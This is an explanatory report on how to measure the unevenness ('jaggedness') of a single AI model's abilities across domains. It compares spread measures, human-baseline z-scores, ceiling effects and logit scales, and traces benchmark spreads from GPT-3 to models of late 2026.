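# Measuring how uneven one AI model's abilities are, and whether the spread has narrowed from GPT-3 onwards

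## What it means for one model's abilities to be uneven

A single large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code, prove theorems, summarise contracts and describe photographs, but no model does all of these equally well. Researchers often call this unevenness "jaggedness", a word that came into use in 2023. Several groups have since tried to measure it to find out how far apart one model's abilities are, and whether the gap has narrowed between GPT-3 in 2020 and the models of late 2026.

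OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a recent example. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems (The Next Web, 2026; the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%). Two months later, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same model solved only 27.5% of its picture-counting questions, even though the model had three attempts at each and needed to be right only once. Three people had independently answered every one of those questions correctly.

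The contrast is real, but its size partly reflects how Su and colleagues chose their questions. They removed those that models had already mastered, so the 27.5% score is a poor guide to how often Astra miscounts in ordinary use. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) used a different selection of counting tests and measured 82.7% for Astra against 94.0% for people. Counting is a weak spot in both studies, but a much smaller one in the second.

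### Profile, level, spread and shape

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A domain is a group of tasks that a researcher treats as one area of ability, such as mathematics or visual perception. Several benchmarks may test the same domain. A model's capability profile consists of its scores across a stated set of domains.

Rasheed and colleagues drew up such a profile for Astra, with 34 entries from 55 benchmarks, all involving images or video. A list of scores like this does not by itself measure unevenness. Most of the entries run from 0 to 100, but the one for image restoration is 17.7 decibels, and the one for depth estimation is an error of 0.63, where lower is better. Those two scores have to be put on a common scale before anyone can tell how far apart the abilities are.

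Once they are, a profile has three properties that are easy to confuse. Its level is the average score, its spread is how far apart the scores lie, and its shape is which domains are high and which are low. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of the scores from their average. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the average, averaging the squares, and taking the square root.

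An invented example with three domains shows how the properties differ. The earlier model's scores below differ from their average of 50 by 10, 0 and −10, so the average squared difference is about 66.7 and the standard deviation is about 8.2. Four imaginary successors all reach the same higher level.

| Model | Mathematics | Writing | Visual perception | Level | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
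| Earlier model | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 8.2 |
| Successor A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 8.2 |
| Successor B | 95 | 70 | 45 | 70 | 20.4 |
| Successor C | 74 | 70 | 66 | 70 | 3.3 |
| Successor D | 45 | 70 | 95 | 70 | 20.4 |

Successor A improved by the same amount in every domain, so it is just as uneven as the earlier model. Successor B also improved in every domain, including the weakest, but its spread more than doubled. This shows that a model's weak points can improve while its abilities become more uneven. In successor C, the weakest domain gained the most and the spread shrank. Successor D has the same level and spread as B, but with the strengths swapped. Neither number shows this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants the model to read a diagram.

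### Two things that resemble spread

Unevenness within one model is separate from differences between models. Rasheed and colleagues tested six leading systems from different developers. All six scored between about 94 and 98 on reading text in images, but between 14.1 and 23.8 on microscopy and pathology slides, where people score 82.0. The models differ little from one another in either domain, but each is extremely uneven across the two.

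Popular illustrations often confuse unevenness within one model with unevenness across the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) pairs the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with the 50.1% that "the top model" reached on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks. The Indian Express pairs the olympiad results of Google and OpenAI systems with an anecdote about various chatbots, which advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away when he needed to bring his car. Such pairings describe what the field as a whole can and cannot do, and are evidence of spread within one model only if the same model produced both results.

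A model can also give erratic answers to the same question. Su and colleagues asked Astra three times how many rings in a picture had exactly the same colour as a marked one. It answered 56, 78 and 121; the right number was 106. Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts a 2025 experiment in which Apple researchers slightly altered familiar arithmetic problems, for instance by adding that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered versions.

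A model can be unreliable within a domain, getting a question right on one attempt or wording and wrong on another. Researchers can in principle average this out with more attempts and wordings, but in practice it affects domain scores. Suppose two models each get 50% on a counting test at the first attempt. One gets the same half of the questions right every time, and the other has an even chance on each question at each attempt. If one success in three attempts earns credit for a question, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 87.5% on average. A profile that used this rule in some domains and a single attempt in others would show a spread that came partly from the scoring.

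### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Researchers noticed that machines' abilities were uneven before the term "jaggedness" was used for it. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning was easy for machines and basic perception was hard. They also point to the original GPT-3 paper of 2020, which described a model that handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

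The word "jagged" comes from a field experiment on management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023; journal version March 2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus a short lesson in prompting. About half did 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The rest worked on a business case that the researchers had picked because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that case, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the accuracy as 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus the lesson.

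Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Their experiment scored people working with GPT-4 on one set of tasks chosen to suit the model and another chosen to be beyond its abilities. The results are good evidence that the boundary exists and that professionals misjudge it, but they don't measure how GPT-4's own abilities vary across tasks.

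Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied the word "jagged" to the model rather than the frontier in *Jagged Intelligence*, a social-media post of July 2024. He noted that the best models of the time could solve complex mathematics problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger, and could identify thousands of species of dogs and flowers but not tell whether two circles overlap. According to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied within three minutes with a link to it. O'Toole adds that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it before.

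Karpathy's post also compared models with people, which shaped later attempts at measurement. He wrote that many human abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, whereas a model can be far ahead in one ability and far behind in another. He offered no data for this, and Morris and colleagues qualify it by pointing out that no single person is equally good at everything either. They therefore compare a model with the aggregate performance of many people.

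The typical examples have since changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Mollick finds that the jaggedness of Anthropic's newest model is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He describes lapses of taste and judgement instead, such as a research paper that grew to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. This is one user's impression, but it points to a difficulty for measurement, since taste is much harder to mark than a comparison of two numbers.

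### Measuring against people

In this stricter sense, jaggedness is how unevenly a model performs relative to people. Morris and colleagues would call a model smooth if its scores rose and fell across domains exactly as human scores do, even though its raw scores would be uneven.

The comparison needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. It also needs a unit that works across tests, because a ten-point difference may be small on one test and large on another. The usual unit is the z-score, which is the model's score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. A z-score of 0 is the human average, and a z-score of 2 is two standard deviations above it.

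Morris and colleagues calculate z-scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in two examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. They then condense such z-scores into a single "jaggedness index".

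One weakness of the example is that Morris and colleagues treat the people behind the AIME figures as experts, while those behind the ARC figures are not a similarly elite group. Compared with ordinary adults, the model would score far higher in mathematics, and the gap between the two domains would be wider.

### Four choices behind every measurement

Any figure for the spread of one model's abilities depends on four decisions, so two researchers who make them differently can disagree without either being wrong.

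1. The domains. Astra's profile looks very different with Su and colleagues' counting questions in it than with the ones Rasheed and colleagues used. How finely a researcher divides the domains matters as well. Counting belongs to a wider category that Su and colleagues call grounding, where Astra scores 31.7%, and that category disappears in turn into an overall score of 65.6%. Each round of averaging hides some of the unevenness.

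2. The scale. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are equal in percentage points. Counted in mistakes, the first removes a fifth of them and the second about nine tenths. Percentages also stop at 0 and 100, so scores bunch at the ends and hide differences in ability there.

3. The point of comparison. In Rasheed and colleagues' raw figures, Astra is stronger at reading text in images (98.1) than at medical understanding (86.0). The people tested scored 98.0 and 45.5. Relative to them the order flips, with a lead of a tenth of a point in reading and of forty points in medicine. Which people took the test can matter as much as whether the researcher uses a human baseline at all.

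4. The conditions of testing. These include the prompt, the computing budget, the tools and the harness, which is the software that runs the test and manages the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on one set of game-like puzzles: 62.7% with a standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

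Tools make a comparable difference in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 kinds of task that require repeated looking, such as following a rope through its crossings. Without tools, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of the items, against 96.1% for three people. Coding agents, which could write and run their own image-analysis programs, solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. The weakness in vision is therefore nearly total when the bare model is tested, and smaller but still large when the model has its usual tools. Morris and colleagues define their measure for the bare model and an unaided human population, but note that in real use both have calculators and search engines.

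### The model generations

A model generation is a major release in one developer's line of models. Most comparisons over time in this report use OpenAI's line because it is the longest with public test results. Comparisons for the later years also include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models.

| Released | Model | Place in the series |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Starting point; text only |
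| November 2022 | ChatGPT | First mass-market chatbot |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | The model in the consultant experiment |
| Late 2024 | o1 | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning becomes standard |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Newest models |

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

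Models clearly improved over these years, at least in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on a grade-school test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the company's best model had scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and by October 2026 an internal model was solving open research problems. But improvement in one domain doesn't show whether the spread across abilities stayed the same, grew or shrank, as the invented successors A, B and C illustrate.

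GPT-3 could not take in images, so a profile that includes it has to leave out visual perception, the area in which the latest models do worst relative to people. The choice of harness also alters the apparent pace of change, even between neighbouring releases. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same game-like puzzles, which were 70.3% with the standard harness and 100.0% with the other. Its score was 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's with the standard harness, but only 0.1 points higher with the other.

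## Formulas proposed for measuring unevenness

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a four-step formula that reduces a capability profile to a single number, the jaggedness index.

1. For each task on a chosen list, calculate the model's z-score, its distance from the human average in human standard deviations.

2. Clip the z-scores at a limit C. If C is 3, a z-score of 7 becomes 3 and a z-score of −5 becomes −3.

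3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. This is the jaggedness index, J. For N tasks with clipped scores z′ and an average clipped score m, J = √(Σ(z′ − m)² / N).

4. Subtract the previous generation's J from the new one. A negative change means that the model has become smoother, and a positive change that it has become more jagged.

The list may consist of cognitive abilities, practical skills or the work people give to models. Clipping scores at a limit keeps one vastly superhuman score from dominating the rest. Morris and colleagues concede that any limit is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to a human percentile. If human scores follow a bell curve, the 99th percentile is a z-score of 2.3 and the 99.9th is 3.1.

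J lies between 0 and C. A value of 0 means the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task, so a model that is uniformly worse than people counts as perfectly smooth. J reaches C only if half the z-scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower one. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores.

### The Gemini example

Morris and colleagues apply the formula to two generations of Google's Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro has z-scores of 1.99 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and −1.02 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Their average is 0.49 and each lies 1.50 away from it, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME and 75% on ARC, which gives z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, an average of 1.38 and a J of 0.91. Mathematics improved by 0.30 human standard deviations and visual reasoning, the weaker ability, by 1.49, so J fell by 0.60 (calculated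 before rounding).

Morris and colleagues read the fall as a sign that Gemini's capabilities are becoming smoother, though they call the two-task comparison a simplified scenario. They use the z-scores to illustrate the method, don't endorse the two tests, and leave measuring real models to later research. But the problems with this example would also affect a serious study that used the same formula.

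The first problem is that both tests have a maximum score. AIME has 15 questions, so the highest possible z-score is (15 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 2.50. On ARC it is (100 − 64.2) / 22.8, or 1.57. A model that answered everything correctly on both tests would still have a J of 0.47, and one that got everything wrong would have a J of 0.52.

| Model | AIME 2025 (z) | ARC-AGI-1 (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
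| Nothing right on either test | −1.78 | −2.82 | −2.30 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Everything right on both tests | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

Real models have scored at both ends of these scales. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 (quoted in Willison, 2024), and LLM Stats' *AIME 2025*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 100% on the mathematics test. If a line of models started at zero on both tests and ended with perfect scores, its J would be about 0.5 at the start and the end, so any rise above that level in between would have to be followed by a fall.

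The tests' maximum scores explain much of the fall in Gemini's J. The highest possible mathematics z-score is 2.50, so a model with an average z-score of 1.38, like Gemini 3 Pro, must score at least 0.26 in visual reasoning and can have a J of at most 1.12. The rise in Gemini's average therefore forced J down by at least 0.38. Only the other 0.22 depended on how Gemini 3 Pro's improvement was divided between the two abilities.

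### What clipping hides

No z-score in the Gemini example reaches a limit of 3, because even a perfect AIME score falls below it. On a harder test, clipping would hide gains above the limit, just as a maximum score does. Suppose a model's z-score in mathematics rises from 4 to 10 while its z-score in vision rises from −1 to 1. The gap between them grows from 5 to 9. With clipping at 3, the mathematics score stays at 3, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2 and J falls from 2 to 1, wrongly indicating that the model has become less uneven.

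A higher limit would fix this case but would expose another problem with J, which divides by the human standard deviation. Where people are all about equally good, that number is small, and modest shortfalls produce large negative z-scores. If people averaged 98% on a test with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a model with 94% would have a z-score of −4, although it got only four more questions in a hundred wrong. Where everyone gets everything right, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. This happens with the counting questions Su and colleagues used, which all three of their human testers answered correctly. One could assign the model the lowest permitted value, −C, but then the measured size of one of the best-documented weaknesses would depend entirely on the choice of limit.

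### Two groups of people

The human figures in the example come from very different groups. AIME is a three-hour examination for American school students who did well in an earlier competition. In recent years, roughly the top 13–15% of those who sat the harder of two qualifying papers have qualified, and the top 6–8% of those who sat the easier one. The average of 6.24 is for one of the two AIME papers set in 2025. The benchmark for AI models combines both papers and so contains 30 problems, according to UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2025*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.20 out of 15 is therefore converted from a score of 88%. Comparing it with the human average for a single paper makes little difference, since people averaged 6.16 on the other.

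The ARC figures come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of 946 online workers aged 18 and over, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each received $10 and had three attempts at each of five puzzles, chosen at random from a public set of 400. About a quarter dropped out before finishing. LeGris and colleagues describe the resulting average as what a typical worker on that site will do at that rate of pay, not as a universal estimate of human ability.

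A more serious problem with the example is that the ARC standard deviation measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, whereas a z-score requires a measure of how much people differ in skill. LeGris and colleagues calculated the share of people who solved each of the 400 puzzles, then averaged those shares. The 22.8 points are the standard deviation of the shares.

Morris and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score of −1.02 as roughly the bottom 16% of human performance, which assumes that human scores follow a bell curve. But in the study, 33.8% of participants solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Gemini solved 41% of the puzzles, so it did better than the 16.7% who solved none and ranks above the bottom 16%.

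The same two results imply that the standard deviation across people was at least about 33.4 points, the value it would have if everyone else had achieved the same score. With that figure, which is closer to what the formula calls for, J is 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Pro, a fall of 0.36 instead of 0.60. The correction is rough because some of the variation among people was luck, and five puzzles are too few to separate luck from skill.

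J also depends on how many attempts people are allowed. People solved 47.8% of the puzzles at the first attempt and 64.2% within three. Using the one-attempt average and its standard deviation of 23.2 instead of the three-attempt figures changes J to 1.14 for the older model and 0.56 for the newer one. The models and the people were probably also tested on different sets of puzzles. Morris and colleagues cite ARC Prize's leaderboard for the models, and according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the results ARC Prize verifies come from a semi-private set.

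Every weakness in the human data also affects J, and reporting J to two decimal places suggests far more precision than the inputs have. These problems are not flaws in the idea of comparing a model with people.

### Other measures of spread

The standard deviation is only one way to summarise how far apart a set of scores lies. There are three common alternatives.

The range is the highest score minus the lowest.

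The median absolute deviation is the middle value of the scores' distances from their median. Morris and colleagues mention it as an alternative to clipping, because a few extreme scores barely affect it.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so it measures the spread relative to the level.

In the Gemini example, replacing J with either of the first two measures makes no difference, because with two scores the range is always twice the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation equals it. The measures can produce different rankings only for longer profiles, such as these invented ones with five z-scores each.

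| z-scores | Range | Standard deviation | J with C = 3 | Median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0, −2 | 4 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 0, −2, −2 | 4 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, −2 | 12 | 4.27 | 1.60 | 0 |

The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so it is the same for the first two profiles, although the second is uneven almost throughout. Adding a test can widen the range but never narrow it, which makes ranges from studies with different numbers of tests hard to compare. The median absolute deviation is zero for the first and third profiles because most of their scores are identical, so it doesn't reflect the isolated peaks and troughs that first made people talk about jaggedness.

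J falls between the two. It reflects the peak of 10 in the third profile, but its value there is only 3. It also depends on how many tests represent each ability. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile contained ten mathematics tests with a z-score of 1.99 and still only one visual test, J would be 0.86 instead of 1.50, while the range would stay at 3.01. All of these measures discard the shape of the profile. They also don't distinguish between weak domains improving and strong ones getting worse when the spread narrows, so they need to be read alongside the average. Power-mean scores, which are averages that penalise weak domains, instead combine level and spread in one number.

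The coefficient of variation needs a scale with a true zero. It does not work for z-scores, whose average can be zero or negative, and the first two profiles in the table therefore have no coefficient of variation. It works for percentages, but the result depends on whether one counts successes or mistakes. Successor A, one of the invented models introduced earlier, went from scores of 60, 50 and 40 to scores of 80, 70 and 60. The standard deviation stayed at 8.2, but the average score rose from 50% to 70%, so the average error rate fell from 50% to 30%. The coefficient of variation therefore fell from 0.16 to 0.12 when calculated from scores, but rose from 0.16 to 0.27 when calculated from error rates.

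The Gemini scores show how much this can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on AIME and 41% on ARC, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% and 75%.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1.50 | 0.91 | −40% |
| Standard deviation of the percentages | 23.5 | 10.0 | −57% |
| Coefficient of variation, correct answers | 0.36 | 0.12 | −68% |
| Coefficient of variation, mistakes | 0.66 | 0.67 | +1% |

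The last row is flat because the newer model made fewer than half as many mistakes on both tests. Errors fell from 12% to 5% in mathematics and from 59% to 25% on the puzzles, so in both generations Gemini went wrong about five times as often on the puzzles as in mathematics. A reader who wants to know how many more puzzles the model can now solve will see a large narrowing, while one who wants to know where its remaining mistakes will occur will see none. Both questions are reasonable, and there is no formula for choosing between them.

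### Two theories of why unevenness persists

Two theoretical papers from 2026 predict how unevenness should change as models grow or train for longer. Both derive their results from assumptions rather than from measurements of models, and each defines unevenness differently.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number that drifts randomly along the line, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points. For a task between two of these points, it makes the best available guess by drawing a straight line between the two known answers.

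The expected squared error of that guess is ab / (a + b), where a and b are the distances to the nearest known point on each side. In a gap of length 4, the error is 0.75 a quarter of the way along and 1 in the middle. A user who doesn't know where the gaps are can get a good answer to one question and a bad answer to a similar-looking one.

Gans treats progress in AI as an increase in the density of known points, λ. The average gap between points is 1/λ, and because the points are scattered at random, the standard deviation of the gaps is also 1/λ. Doubling the density improves quality by halving the average error at a randomly chosen task, 1/(3λ). It also halves both the mean and the standard deviation of the gaps, so their coefficient of variation, which measures relative unevenness, remains exactly 1.

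He illustrates this with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of a walker's path across the bridge is on the long spans, so the average span length over the distance walked is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the path is still on the long ones.

Whether unevenness persists with scaling depends on the choice of measure. The standard deviation of the bridge's spans falls from 3 metres to 1.5, so the bridge has become more even in absolute terms, but the coefficient of variation stays at 0.6. If a pass-or-fail test counts a task as solved whenever the error is below some fixed tolerance, nearly every task is solved once the known points are dense enough, and the unevenness disappears from the scores even though the relative sizes of the gaps have not changed.

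Gans describes a different kind of unevenness from the one J measures. In his basic model the known points are equally dense everywhere, so every long stretch of the line has about the same average error. If a domain is a long stretch, the AI has no strong or weak domains, only good and bad patches within each. Gans notes that letting the density vary along the line would produce regions that stay hard. The constant ratio comes from the assumption that new knowledge is added at random points. If developers aimed new training data at the longest gaps, relative unevenness would fall, and Gans treats this as a separate way to improve a model. The constant five-to-one ratio in Gemini's mistakes fits his prediction, but two tests and two models are far too little evidence to support it.

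Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, look at training rather than the finished model. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each of which reduces its error on the training objective. A step may help one ability much more than another. Shu and Wei give each ability a share of every step, with the shares for each step adding up to 1. They then add up each ability's shares over all of training, giving larger steps more weight. The total, W, is the training effort that went into that ability.

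Their three main assumptions are that abilities change smoothly as the parameters change, that no step reduces any of the abilities under study, and that each unit of effort yields a gain between two constants, α and β. From these they derive that the variance of the gains (the square of their standard deviation) is at least α² times the variance of W, minus a small error term. So if training concentrates on a few abilities, the gains must be uneven. They expect larger models to stay uneven for the same reason, as long as the training objective remains narrow.

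However, the proof of the lower limit works only if α and β are equal. Suppose that one ability receives two units of effort at a stage of training when each unit yields one point, and another receives one unit at a stage when each unit yields two. Both gain two points, so the variance of the gains is zero. But with α = 1 and β = 2, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.25, apart from the error term. Neglected abilities may well improve less, but the theorem proves this only if effort is equally productive throughout training.

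Even a sound version would not show whether profiles are narrowing, because uneven gains can make a profile more even. The invented successor C gained 14 points in mathematics, 20 in writing and 26 in visual perception. Its development was jagged by Shu and Wei's definition, yet its spread fell from 8.2 to 3.3 because the weakest domain gained the most. Their definition matches the spread of the finished profile only if all abilities start from the same level. This is roughly true at the beginning of training, but not between one generation and the next.

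Shu and Wei acknowledge that a model can be divided into abilities in more than one way and that their results depend on the division. They propose recording where the effort goes while a real model trains, then checking whether early concentration of effort predicts later unevenness better than the model's size does.

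## Evidence from raw test scores, and the effects of floors and ceilings

Published test scores are the most direct evidence of whether one model's spread has changed, and they go back to GPT-3. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answer options each, so random guessing earns 25%. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions per subject. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from real exam results and partly from educated guesses.

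GPT-3 averaged 43.9%. Its best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%, barely better than guessing. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were in science or mathematics and involved calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues called its performance "lopsided" and noted that it had learned subjects in an odd order for a student. For example, it scored 47.4% in college medicine and 35.0% in college mathematics, but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics.

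GPT-3's arithmetic was more uneven still. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested it on ten kinds of calculation, with 2,000 problems each, and accepted only exact answers. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. Its average over all ten tasks was about 49%, but its score on nearly every task was far from that. However, people also find longer sums harder, so much of the 90-point spread between its best and worst scores may not be jaggedness.

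### The spread across MMLU subjects since GPT-3

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the 57 subjects into four groups, and later papers report scores for the same groups. The GPT-3 scores below are from Hendrycks and colleagues. Those for Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models, are from *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first LLaMA models, and those for GPT-4o are from *MMLU-SR* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The last column is the standard deviation of the four group scores, in percentage points.

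| Model | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smaller version (2020) | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3, full size (2020) | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 5.6 |
| Gopher (2021) | 56.2 | 71.9 | 47.4 | 66.1 | 9.4 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 63.6 | 79.3 | 54.9 | 73.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.0 | 90.6 | 77.1 | 85.4 | 5.1 |

Judging by raw scores, models seem to have become more uneven until about 2022 and then more even. But the smaller GPT-3 has almost no spread because it was close to guessing in every subject.

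The spread grew as scores in some subjects rose well above the guessing level and scores in others did not. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher beat GPT-3 in 55 of the 57 subjects. The exceptions were abstract algebra and high school mathematics, where both models did very badly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored above 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law, but did worse than Gopher in four others, including college mathematics and formal logic.

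The gap between subjects also widened among OpenAI's own models. Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on programming code, scored 72.3% in college medicine, 54.8% in elementary mathematics and 37.0% in college mathematics, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022). The gap between the best and worst of these three subjects was 17.5 points for GPT-3 and 35.3 for Codex.

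By the time of GPT-4o, scores in the strongest subjects were nearing the maximum. GPT-4o scores 11.3 points higher than Chinchilla in social sciences and 22.2 points higher in STEM.

Wang and colleagues list GPT-4o's scores in 25 humanities and social science subjects. The averages for the two groups are only 2.6 points apart, but the subject scores range from 71.1% in econometrics to 98.4% in high school government and politics, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

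The fall from 5.6 for GPT-3 to 5.1 for GPT-4o is too small to mean anything, since the scores come from teams with different methods. Hendrycks and colleagues give more weight to subjects with more questions, whereas Wang and colleagues' group averages count every subject equally. Prompts also affect scores. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models in a standardised way and got results up to 5.0 points away from the published ones. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, compared with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported. There is no reason to expect differences in method to shift all subjects equally, so they could also change the spread. Mai and Liang's leaderboard gives results for all 57 subjects, so it is a better basis for comparing generations than scores collected from separate papers.

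*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025) gives an overall MMLU score of 92.2% for both o3 and GPT-5. An overall score doesn't show the spread between subjects, but a high one limits it, as in the Gemini example. Because scores can't exceed 100%, no subject can be more than 7.8 points above an average of 92.2%, which is less than the 11.4 points by which Chinchilla's social sciences score exceeded the average of its four groups.

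### Ceiling effects and the logit scale

This narrowing near the top of a scale is a ceiling effect, and it can occur even if a model's relative abilities stay the same. Suppose a model scores 60% in one domain and 80% in another, and its successor scores 95% and 98.1%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 3.1.

The gap hasn't changed when it is measured by the odds of a right answer. At 60% the model gets 1.5 questions right for each one it gets wrong, and at 80% it gets 4 right, so the odds are about 2.7 times as high in the stronger domain. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1 and at 98.1% they are about 51 to 1, which is again about 2.7 times as high.

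The logit turns this ratio into a difference. It is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p between 0 and 1. The earlier model's logits are 0.41 and 1.39, and its successor's are 2.94 and 3.93, a gap of about 0.98 in each case. The logit scale has no maximum, so the gap need not shrink as a model keeps improving.

Real scores behave in much the same way. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) scores many models on the same ten subjects, each out of 10. The table treats these scores as percentages.

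| Model | Average | Spread in points | Spread in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.6 | 7.4 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 5.2 | 0.35 |
| o1 | 87.5 | 4.5 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.2 | 3.9 | 0.46 |

In points, the spread falls by almost half from the first row to the last. In logits, it barely changes across the three OpenAI models, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has the largest spread despite having the smallest in points. The spread in points seems to depend more on a model's average score than on its release date. The small reasoning model o1-mini came out after GPT-4 Turbo but had almost the same average (73.9) and spread (7.5 points). The logits here are only approximate because they are based on marks out of ten, not counts of right and wrong answers.

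A harder test moves scores away from the ceiling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares several models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 Turbo by similar margins on both (14.4 and 15.6 points). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 89.9% on MMLU, near the top of the scale, beats GPT-4 by only 4.8 points on that test and by 12.2 on MMLU-Pro.

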